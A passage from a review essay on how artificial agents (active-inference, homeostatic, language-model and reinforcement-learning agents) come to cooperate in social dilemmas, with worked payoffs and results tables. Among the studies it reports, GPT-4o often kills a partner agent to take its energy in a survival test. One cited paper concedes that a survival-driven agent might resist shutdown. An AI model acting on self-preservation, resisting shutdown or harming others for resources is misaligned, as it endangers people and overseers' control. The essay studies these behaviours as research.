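| 3 | 3, with a lower payoff for deserting | Nobody hunted in most runs | 58% |
| 3 | 2 at first, then 3 | The group moved towards all three hunting | 19%, then 71% |

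Ruiz-Serra and colleagues find it somewhat paradoxical that all three agents cooperated when two were enough and none did when all three were needed. The chicken phase helps explain this because it leaves two cooperators and one defector. If two hunters are enough, the cooperators already hunt successfully, and the defector raises its payoff from 3 to 4 by joining them.

If the hunt needs all three agents, each cooperator sees that one of the others is a defector, expects the hunt to fail and leaves. The defector sees two cooperators and has a reason to join, but they are leaving. The researchers describe such a role reversal in a two-player run, where the former defector began to cooperate just as its partner began to defect. After a period of confusion, both settled on hunting.

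Playing the easier game first works because it changes what the agents expect. By the time a hunt needs all three agents, each has seen the other two hunt, so staying is its best choice. In these simulations, starting with the easier game increased cooperation more than lowering the payoff for deserting did. The researchers describe the effect as trust, meaning that each agent assigns a high probability to the others hunting.

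They also added up the agents' expected free energies. The total is higher, and therefore worse, for a group hunting hares than for one hunting a stag, yet many groups kept hunting hares while each member minimised its own expected free energy. In three-player chicken, the total rose as the group settled down. However, it can rise without anyone's payoff falling, because it also includes expected information gain, which shrinks as agents become predictable.

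The stag hunt results concern coordination, since an agent gives up nothing by staying with a successful hunt. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also give payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, but they report runs only of chicken and the stag hunt.

### Understanding the other agent

In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) gave one of two agents a model of the other's beliefs and goals. The agents started in opposite corners of a nine-square grid and had to swap places. The shortest route for both was through the middle, where a collision would leave them stuck permanently.

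Without the model, both agents went through the middle and got stuck. With it, one agent predicted the other's route and went around. In another task, both agents knew of an apple in one corner. Without the model, both went for it, but only one could eat it. With the model, one agent looked elsewhere and found another apple.

Neither agent had any preference about how the other fared. The one with the model took the longer route because it would otherwise have got stuck, much as a selfish driver swerves in chicken. Its understanding helped both agents, but it gave way while its partner went straight through. Pitliya and colleagues tested only situations where the agents' goals were fairly compatible, and they told the agent with the model what its partner's goals were. They had not yet checked their results across different random seeds.

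Sharing beliefs is part of the free-energy argument for cooperation, but it can go wrong even among agents with the same goal. In *Belief sharing*, Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024) had agents search a network of locations for an object and tell each other where they thought it was. Each agent treated the others' beliefs as new evidence.

Suppose two agents have heard the same rumour, and each is 60% confident that the object is in the first of two possible places. If they combine their beliefs as though they were independent, both become 69% confident. A second exchange raises their confidence to 84% and a third to 96%, though neither has looked anywhere. In one of the simulations, four agents started with a strong but mistaken belief about where the object was. All four eventually went to that place and repeatedly failed to see the object, but each kept its belief because the others'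 messages outweighed what it saw.

Çatal and colleagues solved both problems by having the agents share their observations rather than their conclusions. These simulations don't test whether agents would share honestly if lying benefited them, because no agent could gain by misleading another.

### How much concern is enough

In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) separated predicting another agent from caring about it. They gave each agent a fixed weight λ, the share of its score that depends on its partner's payoff, and called this weight empathy.

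The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose I think you will cooperate with probability *p*. If you do, cooperating costs me 2, because I get 3 instead of 5. If you don't, it costs me 1, because I get 0 instead of 1. My expected cost is therefore 1 + *p*. My cooperation is worth 3 to you if you cooperate (3 instead of 0) and 4 if you defect (5 instead of 1), so your expected gain is 4 − *p*. Looking one round ahead, I should cooperate if

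λ(4 − *p*) > (1 − λ)(1 + *p*), or λ > (1 + *p*)/5.

An agent cooperates with a partner who always cooperates only if λ, its concern for the partner, is above 0.4. If the partner always defects, the threshold is only 0.2, because the agent gives up less by cooperating and the partner gains more. An agent with λ at 0.3 would therefore cooperate with a partner who always defects and defect against one who always cooperates.

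Albarracin and colleagues ran pairs of agents for 100 rounds with every combination of weights. The agents nearly always defected when both weights were low and nearly always cooperated when both were high. The table shows the results for equal weights, with and without a module that learned about the partner from its moves. The second column is a calculation that assumes each agent applies the threshold rule with the paper's action precision of 4 and estimates its partner's behaviour correctly.

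| λ of both agents | Mutual cooperation, calculated | Simulated, with learning about the partner | Simulated, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 55% | 53% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.7 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The one-round arithmetic accounts for most of the map. In the simulations with learning, mutual cooperation passes 50% at a weight of about 0.40, which is the threshold against a partner certain to cooperate. The researchers calculate that agents without learning are indifferent between cooperating and defecting at 0.420. This is slightly higher because the agents' model of the partner predicts a little less cooperation after they cooperate than after they defect. The agents choose with some randomness, so cooperation rises smoothly with the weight, and by the researchers' formula it rises fastest at 0.451.

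A different boundary appears when Albarracin and colleagues hold the partner's weight at 0.7 and vary only the other agent's. In one analysis, mutual cooperation is 49% at a weight of 0.20 and 73% at 0.25. In another, with the same partner and learning also switched off, it is 1.8% at 0.2 and 47% at 0.4. They conclude that the boundary depends on the path taken through the combinations of weights.

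The threshold rule offers a simpler explanation, which is that the agents in the two analyses apparently made opposite forecasts about the same cooperative partner. At a precision of 4, an agent that expects defection cooperates 50% of the time at a weight of 0.2 and 73% at 0.25. An agent that expects cooperation cooperates 1.8% of the time at 0.2 and 50% at 0.4. These figures closely match the two analyses.

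### Concern without protection

The more caring agent gets a lower payoff whenever the weights are very unequal. When an agent with a weight of 0.6 played a selfish one, the caring agent cooperated and the selfish one defected. The selfish agent's payoff was about 5 higher per round, the largest possible difference.

Albarracin and colleagues found that a caring agent facing a constant defector predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly, cooperated anyway, and earned nothing in 100 rounds. The agent gives its own payoff a weight of 0.4 and its partner's a weight of 0.6, so being exploited is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3 to it, as much as mutual cooperation, whereas defecting back would be worth 1.

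A victim with these preferences isn't surprised in either sense, since it expects the defection and gets an outcome it values. The suggestion that exploitation can't last because it surprises the victim therefore doesn't apply to it. To protect itself, the agent would have to lower λ when its partner doesn't reciprocate, which the researchers haven't yet built in. Against tit-for-tat, the same agent didn't harm itself, and both players averaged 2.98.

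### Prediction and planning without concern

Albarracin and colleagues also gave selfish agents the module that learns about the partner. Two of these agents never cooperated with each other, and neither did two selfish agents without the module. Two agents with the module and a weight of 0.6 cooperated in 95% of rounds. The researchers take this as evidence that predicting a partner doesn't produce cooperation unless the agent also values the partner's outcome.

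The selfish agents could hardly have done anything but defect. In this comparison, every agent looked only one round ahead and used the same forecast of its partner's move whether it was considering cooperating or defecting, so defecting gave a selfish agent a higher payoff whatever it predicted. Such forecasts can change a selfish agent's choice only if it plans far enough ahead for its partner to respond.

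The effect of planning further ahead depended on the partner. Against tit-for-tat, an agent with a weight of 0.3 cooperated 47% of the time when it looked one round ahead and 95% when it looked two rounds ahead. Its average payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93. Between agents with equal weights, letting one plan three rounds ahead slightly reduced cooperation near the boundary, from 53% to 46% at a weight of 0.4. These agents hardly responded to each other's last move, so cooperating now did little to increase later cooperation.

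A completely selfish agent would also benefit from planning ahead against tit-for-tat. Over two rounds, if tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6, while cooperating and then defecting earns 3 + 5 = 8. The agent therefore cooperates, intending to defect in the next round. In that round, it makes a new two-round plan and cooperates again for the same reason. If it predicts tit-for-tat correctly, it can keep cooperating indefinitely with λ at zero.

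So an agent in this model that looks only one round ahead cooperates only if it cares about its partner, but one that plans further may cooperate without caring. Demekas and colleagues' selfish agents also looked only one round ahead, but they came to cooperate because they made a separate forecast for each of their own actions. Albarracin and colleagues suggest that patient self-interest could partly replace λ in their model, for instance when agents have reputations or can choose their partners.

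### What two or three agents can show

A simulation this small can show that an outcome is possible, and researchers can change one thing at a time to find out why it happens. In Demekas and colleagues' model, selfish active-inference agents can come to cooperate but can also fail to when their learning rates differ, so neither cooperation nor defection is inevitable. We can't infer from this how often AI agents in use would cooperate, because that depends on how alike they are, whom they meet and what their developers trained them to want.

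Sometimes only one side of the game is an active-inference agent. In *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026), one such agent decides how much to invest with each of four partners. It gains half a unit for every unit invested if the partner cooperates and loses the whole unit if the partner defects, so it gains on average by investing when the chance of cooperation is above two thirds. The partners follow scripted probabilities and do no inference. This design can test whether an agent learns whom to trust, but not whether two learning agents would come to trust each other.

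Larger groups also have problems that pairs don't. In a two-player game, I can punish your defection by defecting myself. In a public goods game with ten players, if one defects and I withhold my contribution in response, I also punish the eight who did nothing wrong. Larger groups can also form factions or gang up on one agent. In these simulations, agents couldn't leave a bad partner.

The sharp rise in cooperation around a weight of 0.4 doesn't mean that a society of agents would have a tipping point there. Albarracin and colleagues compared the rise with a phase transition, such as water freezing, and found that it didn't behave like one as they lengthened the game. To test for a real phase transition, they would need large populations, in which each agent's behaviour depends on what many others do.

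Their agents also could not acquire concern for each other, since the researchers set λ by hand. The group is now working on agents that adjust λ according to their own supply of resources.

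## Experiments with agents that regulate an internal state

A player in the prisoner's dilemma always prefers a higher payoff, but many needs can be fully met. Once a delivery robot has charged its battery, it gains nothing by staying on the charger, so it may leave the charger free for other robots even if it doesn't care about them.

Researchers model such needs with homeostatic agents. Each agent acts to reduce its drive, which measures how far an internal quantity is from its set level. Too much of that quantity can therefore be as bad for the agent as too little.

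### Ten units or six

Suppose two agents each need 4 units of food, and each agent's drive is the square of the difference between the food it has and 4. An agent with 4 units has a drive of 0, and one with 2 or 6 units has a drive of 4.

If there are 10 units, each of the two agents takes 4, which leaves 2 that neither needs. If the first agent to arrive had no limit on its need, it would take all 10. If there are only 6 units, the first agent still takes 4 and the second gets 2, so each agent does better by arriving first.

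Now suppose the first agent adds *w* times the other's drive to its own. If it takes *x* units, the other gets 6 − *x*, which is *x* − 2 short of its need. The first agent therefore minimises

(*x* − 4)² + *w*(*x* − 2)²,

and the best amount to take is *x* = (4 + 2*w*)/(1 + *w*).

| *w* | First agent takes | Second agent gets | First agent's drive | Second agent's drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
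| 0.5 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Even a little concern for the other agent changes what the agent does here, because taking 3.9 units instead of 4 raises its own drive by 0.01 and lowers the other's by 0.39. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, cooperating became the better choice only once the other-regarding weight λ passed a threshold.

Homeostasis limits greed in the example with 10 units, but it does not make agents help each other in the example with 6. A separate claim is that coupling makes agents help, where coupling means that the partner's drive counts as part of the agent's own.

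### Knowing when to stop

A limited need restrains an agent only if the agent manages to stop. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, built small grid worlds that test this. In one, an agent simply collects food. In another, it has to keep its food level within a range, and loses points for eating too much as well as too little. The learner in the table is the version of deep Q-learning, a standard kind of reinforcement learning, that did best at regulating its food when the layout varied:

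| Agent | Score for collecting food | Score for keeping food in range |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.85 | −90.75 |
| Deep Q-learning | 19.88 | −90.68 |
| GPT-4o mini (one trial) | 19.95 | −92.75 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 |

The hand-written rules show that regulating food was possible. The learner and the language model collected food about as well as those rules, but regulated it no better than an agent that moved at random.

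*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid, so a language model only had to choose how much to consume at each of 100 steps while random changes pushed its internal level up or down. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini were tested in ten runs each. Both models mostly kept a single quantity near its target. With two independent quantities, both models sometimes behaved sensibly for a while and then drove one quantity far above its target.

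In the most extreme run that Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe, GPT-4o mini finished 10,978 units above a target of 100. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units at a time, although the environment was reporting a penalty of more than 100,000 at each step. They suggest that the models may have been continuing the pattern of their own recent actions and losing track of the instructions. They chose runs to illustrate types of failure and gave no overall failure rates, and both models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to how often current models would fail this way.

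Agents can also run down a shared supply while taking only what they need. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a language model draw electricity from a reserve that refilled itself. They told each copy to keep its own service running, and repeated the experiment with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. When the copies' combined need did not exceed the reserve's maximum refill rate, all three models preserved the reserve.

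When the need was 20% above that rate, early requests averaged 21% above it, so the agents asked for roughly what they needed. On average, the reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7. The agents also depended on the reserve in later rounds, so they were damaging their own future service. Selfishness alone doesn't explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that self-interested users who gave enough weight to the future, for example with a discount factor of 0.95, would have sustained the reserve.

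### A hungry partner at the other end of the corridor

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, asked whether homeostatic agents would learn to feed a hungry partner. They added further tests in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). Their agents learned by homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which the reward is the fall in drive:

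reward = β × (drive before − drive after).

In two of the three environments, the set level is 0, the drive is the square of the energy level, and β is 100. If a meal adds 0.1, an agent at −0.5 earns a reward of 9 by eating, because its drive falls from 0.25 to 0.16. An agent already at 0 would earn −1 by eating.

The simplest environment copies an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, either eats the food or passes it to the other, the Partner, which can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. The game ends if either agent's energy is low for ten steps in a row.

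In the next environment, the Possessor fetches food from one end of a five-position corridor and can carry it to a Partner trapped at the other end. In the last, both agents move around an open field, and an accident occasionally leaves one unable to move until the other feeds it.

Yoshida and Man compared agents that could observe the partner's energy, agents coupled to the partner by adding half its drive to their own (*w* = 0.5), agents with both features, and agents with neither. In all three environments, only the coupled agents learned to help. The survival figures below are averages over 20 trials in the corridor. In these trials, the Possessor saw only an outward expression of the Partner's energy, but could learn to infer that energy from the relation between its own expressions and energy.

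| Condition | Steps before either agent died |
|---|---|
| Observes the partner's state | 342–356 |
| Coupled to the partner's state | 2,147 |
| Both | 2,625–2,812 |

The ranges cover two ways of presenting the partner's state to the agent. The partner uses 0.003 units of energy per step and dies at −1, so if it starts at the set level and never eats, it lasts about 333 steps. Partners of agents that only observed them therefore lived hardly any longer than they would have without help. In the eat-or-pass game, coupled agents that couldn't see the partner's energy passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it. Those that could see the partner's energy passed food mostly when it was low.

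### Why the uncoupled agents didn't help

Helping the Partner in the corridor would have taken the Possessor little effort. One meal replaces the energy an agent uses in 33 steps, while picking up food, delivering it and walking back takes about 10 steps. Moving uses no more energy than standing still. The uncoupled Possessor had time to feed both agents but no reason to feed the Partner. Its appetite was limited, so it left some food uneaten, but the Partner couldn't reach that food.

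Yoshida and Man conclude that agents need some motivation beyond their own homeostasis before they will help. That is right for the eat-or-pass game and the corridor, where the Partner can never return a favour. The Possessor also has little selfish reason to keep the Partner alive, even though the episode ends for both when the Partner starves. The reward depends on changes in drive, so an agent that stays satisfied earns about zero per step and loses almost nothing when the episode ends.

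In the open field, either agent may later need the other's help. But each agent has an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and the agents value a reward 1% less for every step they have to wait. On average, an agent's next accident therefore counts for only about 5% of what it would if it happened now. This makes the open field a weak test of whether patient agents would help each other in case they later need help themselves.

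The 6-unit example shows how selfish homeostatic agents could have a reason to share. Suppose the two agents take turns arriving first. If whoever is first always takes 4, each agent's drive alternates between 0 and 4. If they always split the food equally, each agent's drive stays at 1. Both do better in the long run by splitting, because one large shortage is worse than two small ones.

If one greedy act ends the sharing for good, as under grim trigger, an agent that keeps sharing has an expected total drive of 1/(1 − δ), where δ is again the chance of another round. An agent that grabs 4 units now has an expected total of 4δ/(1 − δ²). Sharing is therefore at least as good when δ is 1/3 or more, even without coupling. As in other repeated games, it is also an equilibrium for each agent to take 4 units whenever it is first, so the agents might never start sharing.

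### How much the coupling result proves

Much of the helping by coupled agents follows from the numbers their designers chose. In the eat-or-pass game, an agent's drive is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. A well-fed Possessor that passes food takes a 10% chance that its own drive will rise by 2.94, an expected rise of 0.29. A hungry Partner's drive falls by 2.94 when it receives the food, and half of that, 1.47, counts for the Possessor. For a Possessor looking one step ahead, passing would be the better choice at any *w* above 0.1.

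The agents still had to learn how to help, including how to read their partners' expressions. That learning usually mattered, but in the corridor some coupled agents kept their partners alive for well over 1,000 steps with an untrained, randomly initialised decoder. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and call for further analysis.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, reproduced the contrast in a hand-written agent that doesn't learn. Its planner scores only the agent's own predicted internal state, but the partner's distress affects that state. Sanyal argues that this differs from rewarding the agent for its partner's welfare. The mechanism is different, but in both cases the designer makes the partner's distress lower the agent's score.

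The agent is simple enough that Sanyal could cut the connection and leave everything else in place. The agent then stopped helping, and it also stopped when it received a false reading of the partner's energy. When it had only one piece of food, it switched from eating the food to passing it on at a coupling strength of about 0.91. In a corridor task, a strength of 0.25 was enough for it to help at a low rate of energy use. At medium and high rates, it never helped, even at a strength of 1.

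Pihlakas also tests food sharing between two agents that need the same tile, where only one can eat at a time. An agent earns points whenever the other eats, so the designer has again built in the reason to share. When the layout varied, trained learners scored between −82 and −90, about the same as random moves, while GPT-4o mini scored 11 in its one trial and hand-written rules scored 41.5. The learners' scores are weak evidence about whether they would share, since similar learners also failed to regulate their own food when alone.

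With language models, an instruction can have the same effect as coupling. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five small models used energy to generate text and earned it by answering questions. A model that reached zero shut down until another donated energy to it. In the standard version, models instructed to maximise their own energy never donated. When they were instructed to maximise the group's total, donations made up 29% of one model's actions and between 3% and 13% of three others'.

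Most donations went to the two largest models, which earned back less than half the energy they spent. The donations kept those models running longer, but on average this used up the group's energy. Under the cooperative instruction, none of the five models earned as much energy as it spent. When Hansen and colleagues stopped deducting more energy from larger models for each piece of text, no model shut down, and none donated under either instruction.

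### From mortality to care

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that care for others can grow out of an agent's need to keep itself alive.

The argument starts with an agent whose body is part of the world, so events can damage its senses, its limbs and even its decision-making. Some damage is permanent, and in the extreme case the agent can never act again. To last in such a world, an agent needs a homeostatic drive to avoid such damaged states.

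Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that, over a long period, an agent best regulates its internal state by keeping its options open. They measure those options by empowerment, which is roughly how much influence an agent's actions have over what happens later, and which is zero for a dead agent. Other agents can widen or narrow an agent's options, so it has a reason to protect partners it relies on. It also has imperfect control of its own body, which blurs the boundary between itself and the world. The researchers think the agent may therefore come to treat a reliable partner as part of itself.

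The early steps have some experimental support. The paper cites simulated agents that seek as much variety as possible in their future actions and states. These agents avoid death without a separate reward for survival, and go straight to food when their energy is low.

There is much less evidence for the step to caring. In one simulation, an agent of this type gives up some of its own freedom of action so that a pet can move around more. The designers didn't give the agent a goal of helping, but they included the pet's states in its representation. The agent seeks variety in everything it represents, so it gains directly when the pet can roam. The simulation doesn't explain why an agent would come to represent the pet's states.

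Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite Yoshida and Man's experiments, in which agents had needs, could die and in some conditions could observe that a partner was hungry. The agents helped only when the designers coupled them. This is evidence that coupling leads to helping, but not that mortality leads to coupling. None of the work Christov-Moore and colleagues cite shows an agent extending its sense of self to a partner without a designer's help.

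An agent also loses its reason to protect a useful partner when that partner stops being useful. Two climbers on one rope need each other until they reach the top. If they then find a single bottle of oxygen, their earlier dependence gives neither a selfish reason to share it. Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that agents who restrict others for short-term gain often reduce their own options in the long run. They leave comparing competitive and cooperative settings to future work and acknowledge that an agent motivated to survive might resist shutdown.

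Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested a case in which the agents had nothing to gain from a long partnership. They placed two copies of a language model side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that ran out of energy died. Each agent could share its energy or kill the other and take its energy, and the prompt contained no instruction to survive.

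GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and shared in 83.3%. GPT-4.1 did neither. These are older models, and each percentage may come from only six trials, since all are multiples of one sixth. But all three models faced the same danger of death, so that danger can't explain why they acted differently. Their training is a more likely reason. Wording also mattered, since GPT-4o attacked in only 16.7% of trials when the prompt presented the situation as a game.

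## Experiments with reinforcement learners in social dilemmas

Unlike language models, most reinforcement learners start an experiment untrained. They gradually favour the actions that have earned them more reward. If two of them learn to cooperate, the cause must be the rewards, the learning rule or the training partners, and researchers can change each separately.

### One learning step

The simplest approach is independent learning, in which each agent follows its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment. A Q-learner, for example, stores an estimate of what each action is worth. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but with a small probability, the exploration rate, it picks an action at random. It then updates the estimate for the action it took:

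new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate),

where α is the learning rate. (In a repeated game, the reward in this formula also includes the discounted value of what the agent expects to earn from then on.)

Suppose two such agents, with no memory of earlier rounds, have been cooperating for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each values cooperation at 3 and defection at 1, and α is 0.1. One of them explores by defecting and gets 5, so its estimate for defection rises to 1 + 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 1.4. If the partner keeps cooperating, the seventh defection raises the estimate to 3.09. This exceeds the agent's estimate of 3 for cooperation, so it now defects by default.

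Each time the agent defects, its cooperating partner gets 0 instead of 3, but the agent's update doesn't include this loss. The partner is also learning, and its estimate of the value of cooperating falls from 3 to 2.7 after the first defection. Once that estimate has fallen far enough, the partner will defect too. The first agent then learns only that defecting no longer yields 5, because its learning rule doesn't connect the change with its own earlier behaviour.

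*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen et al., 2026) shows that in a single-round dilemma, mutual defection is the only outcome in which both learners are making their best choice. Learners that start with optimistic estimates and explore too little can still settle at a point where both actions seem equally good and they cooperate most of the time. When cooperation gives the partner three times what the cooperator gives up, this can happen at any exploration rate below about 42%. Defection would still bring a higher payoff, and the cooperation disappears if the agents explore more, so researchers can easily test for this kind of false cooperation.

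### Earlier work, from 1996 to 2018

In 1996, Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites had Q-learners play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The learners found the best reply to tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy, but had trouble cooperating with another learner, whose strategy changed as it learned. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) suggests that those trials were too short and included too little exploration for much cooperation to appear.

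In 2017, Leibo and colleagues introduced sequential social dilemmas, in which cooperation and defection are whole ways of behaving rather than single moves. In their Gathering game, two independent learners collect apples that grow back. Either can fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove the target from the game for a while. A hit earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for longer, and less often where apples were plentiful. When training changed how often agents fired, they almost always fired more.

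In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and each earns a reward if both are nearby at the capture. They hunted together more when the shared reward was larger. Leibo and colleagues measured the payoffs in both games and found that they form a prisoner's dilemma. Yet some changes to the set-up encourage cooperation in one game and discourage it in the other, so a payoff table isn't enough to predict what learners will do.

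Researchers have since built larger collections of such games. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides one that runs much faster than its predecessors. Guo, Shi and colleagues check that each game is a dilemma by plotting how the rewards for cooperating and defecting depend on what the other agents do.

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), by Jakob Foerster and colleagues, changed the learning rule. An ordinary learner optimises against its partner's present policy, whereas Foerster's agent optimises against the policy its partner will have after one more learning step and accounts for how its own behaviour affects that step. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

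An agent that anticipates how the other player learns has a selfish reason to reward cooperation and punish defection. Suppose that cooperating lowers your payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, and that the discount factor δ is 0.9. I cooperate with probability *x* after you cooperate and *y* after you defect. If your later moves stay the same, cooperating once lowers your payoff by 1 now and adds 0.9 × 3 × (*x* − *y*) in the next round. You learn to defect when *x* and *y* are equal, but when *x* − *y* is above 0.37, you learn to cooperate, which is good for me. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that agents that anticipate each other's learning learn tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

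Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that each agent in this method usually assumes its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false if the partner is also trying to shape it. Some later methods plan across many of the partner's updates instead of modelling its learning step, but the designer then has to divide the agents into fast learners and slow ones that shape them.

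### Cooperation through learning noise

Barfuss and Meylahn studied when simple learners cooperate without any such help. Their two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and see what both did in the last round. An agent gets 1.5 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −0.2 for cooperating against a defector. Three pairs of strategies can be stable under this kind of learning: both always defect, both play grim trigger, or both play Pavlov. Of these, only Pavlov returns to cooperation after an exploratory defection.

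Pavlov is stable only if the agents care enough about the future. The minimum rises with exploration, as their formula shows for these payoffs:

| Exploration rate | Discount factor must be above |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.93 |
| 33% or more | impossible |

A stable outcome may still be hard to reach. If the agents know each other's current strategy exactly and completely replace their old estimates at every update, at most 1.6% of starting points lead to Pavlov. With learning and exploration rates below 0.1, 40% to 50% do. These calculations assume that agents learn from perfect averages, but real learners see only a limited sample of rounds. When Barfuss and Meylahn simulated learning from limited samples, more than 80% of 1,000 runs ended in Pavlov. The runs used a discount factor of 0.99, a learning rate of 0.3, an exploration rate of 0.1 and a few thousand rounds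 between updates.

The sampling noise helps because a few lucky or unlucky rounds can shift an agent's estimates enough to dislodge it from defection. Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that agents are harder to dislodge from Pavlov than from the other two strategies, so more and more simulations end up there. This takes around 100,000 rounds in these simulations and about a million when agents update after every round. An exploration rate of 0.3 kept cooperation low, and a rate of 0.03 made it slower to develop.

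This route also needs a modest temptation to defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that defects once against Pavlov gets 5 and then 1, while one that cooperates gets 3 both times. The totals are equal, so any impatience makes defection better and Pavlov unstable.

Noise does not inherently favour cooperation, since it can also cause agents to stop cooperating. Geng and colleagues find that the fluctuations halve when agents collect four times as many rounds before updating. In a stag hunt, learners with smaller batches of rounds left mutual defection sooner. But in the long run, they spend more time cooperating only if *R* + *S* is greater than *T* + *P*. In the stag hunt described earlier, both sums are 4, so noise would favour neither outcome.

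Learners can also cooperate without knowing anything about each other if their surroundings respond to what they do. Geng and colleagues model a world in which any defection makes cooperation less productive in the next round, until both agents cooperate again. If cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and gives the partner 3 in good times and 1.5 in bad, steady cooperation is stable when the discount factor is above 0.67. This best supports the view that interdependence is enough, because selfish agents protect a shared environment that they need. But the damage has to come quickly, and cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. In a public goods version with a discount factor of 0.9, where the pot is multiplied by 3 in good times and 1.5 in bad, cooperation is stable in groups of four but not in groups of five.

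### Motives selected for the group's success

Designers can change what learners find rewarding, as they did with the coupled homeostatic agents, instead of waiting for selfish learners to cooperate. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) used a form of natural selection to choose the agents' motives. Five agents at a time played either Harvest, the apple game in which greedy picking ruins the supply, or Cleanup. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water source, and it earns no reward for cleaning.

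Each agent had a small "reward network" that turned the recent rewards of all five players into an extra reward for that agent. Agents learned within their lifetimes, while selection slowly changed the networks.

| How the extra motives evolved | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No extra motives | Total reward near 0 | Total reward about 400 |
| Own network for each agent, random partners | No better | Moderately better |
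| Own network for each agent, cooperators grouped together | Very high | Very high |
| One network shared by all five, selected on the group's total | Very high | Very high |

When agents with their own networks met at random, selection favoured selfish agents. Grouping cooperators together prevented this, but it required ranking the agents by how cooperative they had been. Grouping them without the extra motives achieved nothing. The shared network worked with random partners because no agent could gain an advantage over the others in its group by having a more selfish network.

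The agents' altruistic motives emerged without anyone writing them by hand, and they differed between the two games. In Cleanup, it seems to have been enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding, while Harvest needed something more complex. But the designers built in pressure towards altruism by selecting the shared networks for the group's total reward, and they gave every agent perfect knowledge of the others' rewards.

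### Reputation and who benefits from it

Reputation leaves an agent's rewards alone and changes how others treat it. The researcher supplies a social norm, a rule that labels an agent good or bad after each choice to help or refuse someone. In four common norms, helping a good agent is good and refusing one is bad. They differ over how to treat bad agents. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested them on 500 Q-learners that met at random:

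| Norm | Helping a bad agent is | Refusing a bad agent is | What the learners did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | Cooperated |
| Simple standing | good | good | Cooperated |
| Image scoring | good | bad | Defected |
| Shunning | bad | bad | Defected |

Cooperation developed under stern judging and simple standing, the two norms that let an agent refuse a bad partner without damaging its own reputation. Both needed a critical mass of agents that helped only those in good standing, and once there were enough, the rest quickly followed. Stern judging needed fewer such agents than simple standing.

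Geng and colleagues seem to disagree with Chiva Gil about image scoring. They find that it can sustain cooperation if the discount factor times the probability of knowing a partner's reputation is above *c/b*. But they fixed part of their agents' strategy so that the agents always refuse bad partners. Chiva Gil's agents had to learn to do this, and under image scoring an agent that refuses a bad partner loses its own good reputation.

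A norm can also produce cooperation for some agents at the expense of others. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, divided 50 Q-learners into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5 that differed only in label. The norm could include different rules for judging behaviour towards one's own group and towards the other group. They also calculated which outcomes are stable under each of the 256 possible norms of this kind.

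Under some of the discriminatory norms, the majority can cooperate only among themselves while the minority always defects. If the majority always defects, the minority can't sustain cooperation even internally, but a defecting minority doesn't stop the majority from cooperating internally. Norms that ignore group membership lead to fair outcomes, but not always good ones, because the outcome is also fair when everyone defects.

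Some discriminatory norms can be both fair and cooperative in theory, but reinforcement learners do not always reach that outcome. *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) reports that learners sometimes became fair cooperators under a norm that applies stern judging within groups and image scoring between them, but often ended up in a state where only the majority benefited. With stern judging for everyone, learners came close to the predicted fairness and cooperation when the benefit of helping was ten times what the helper gave up. With a smaller benefit, success depended heavily on how many agents started out cooperative.

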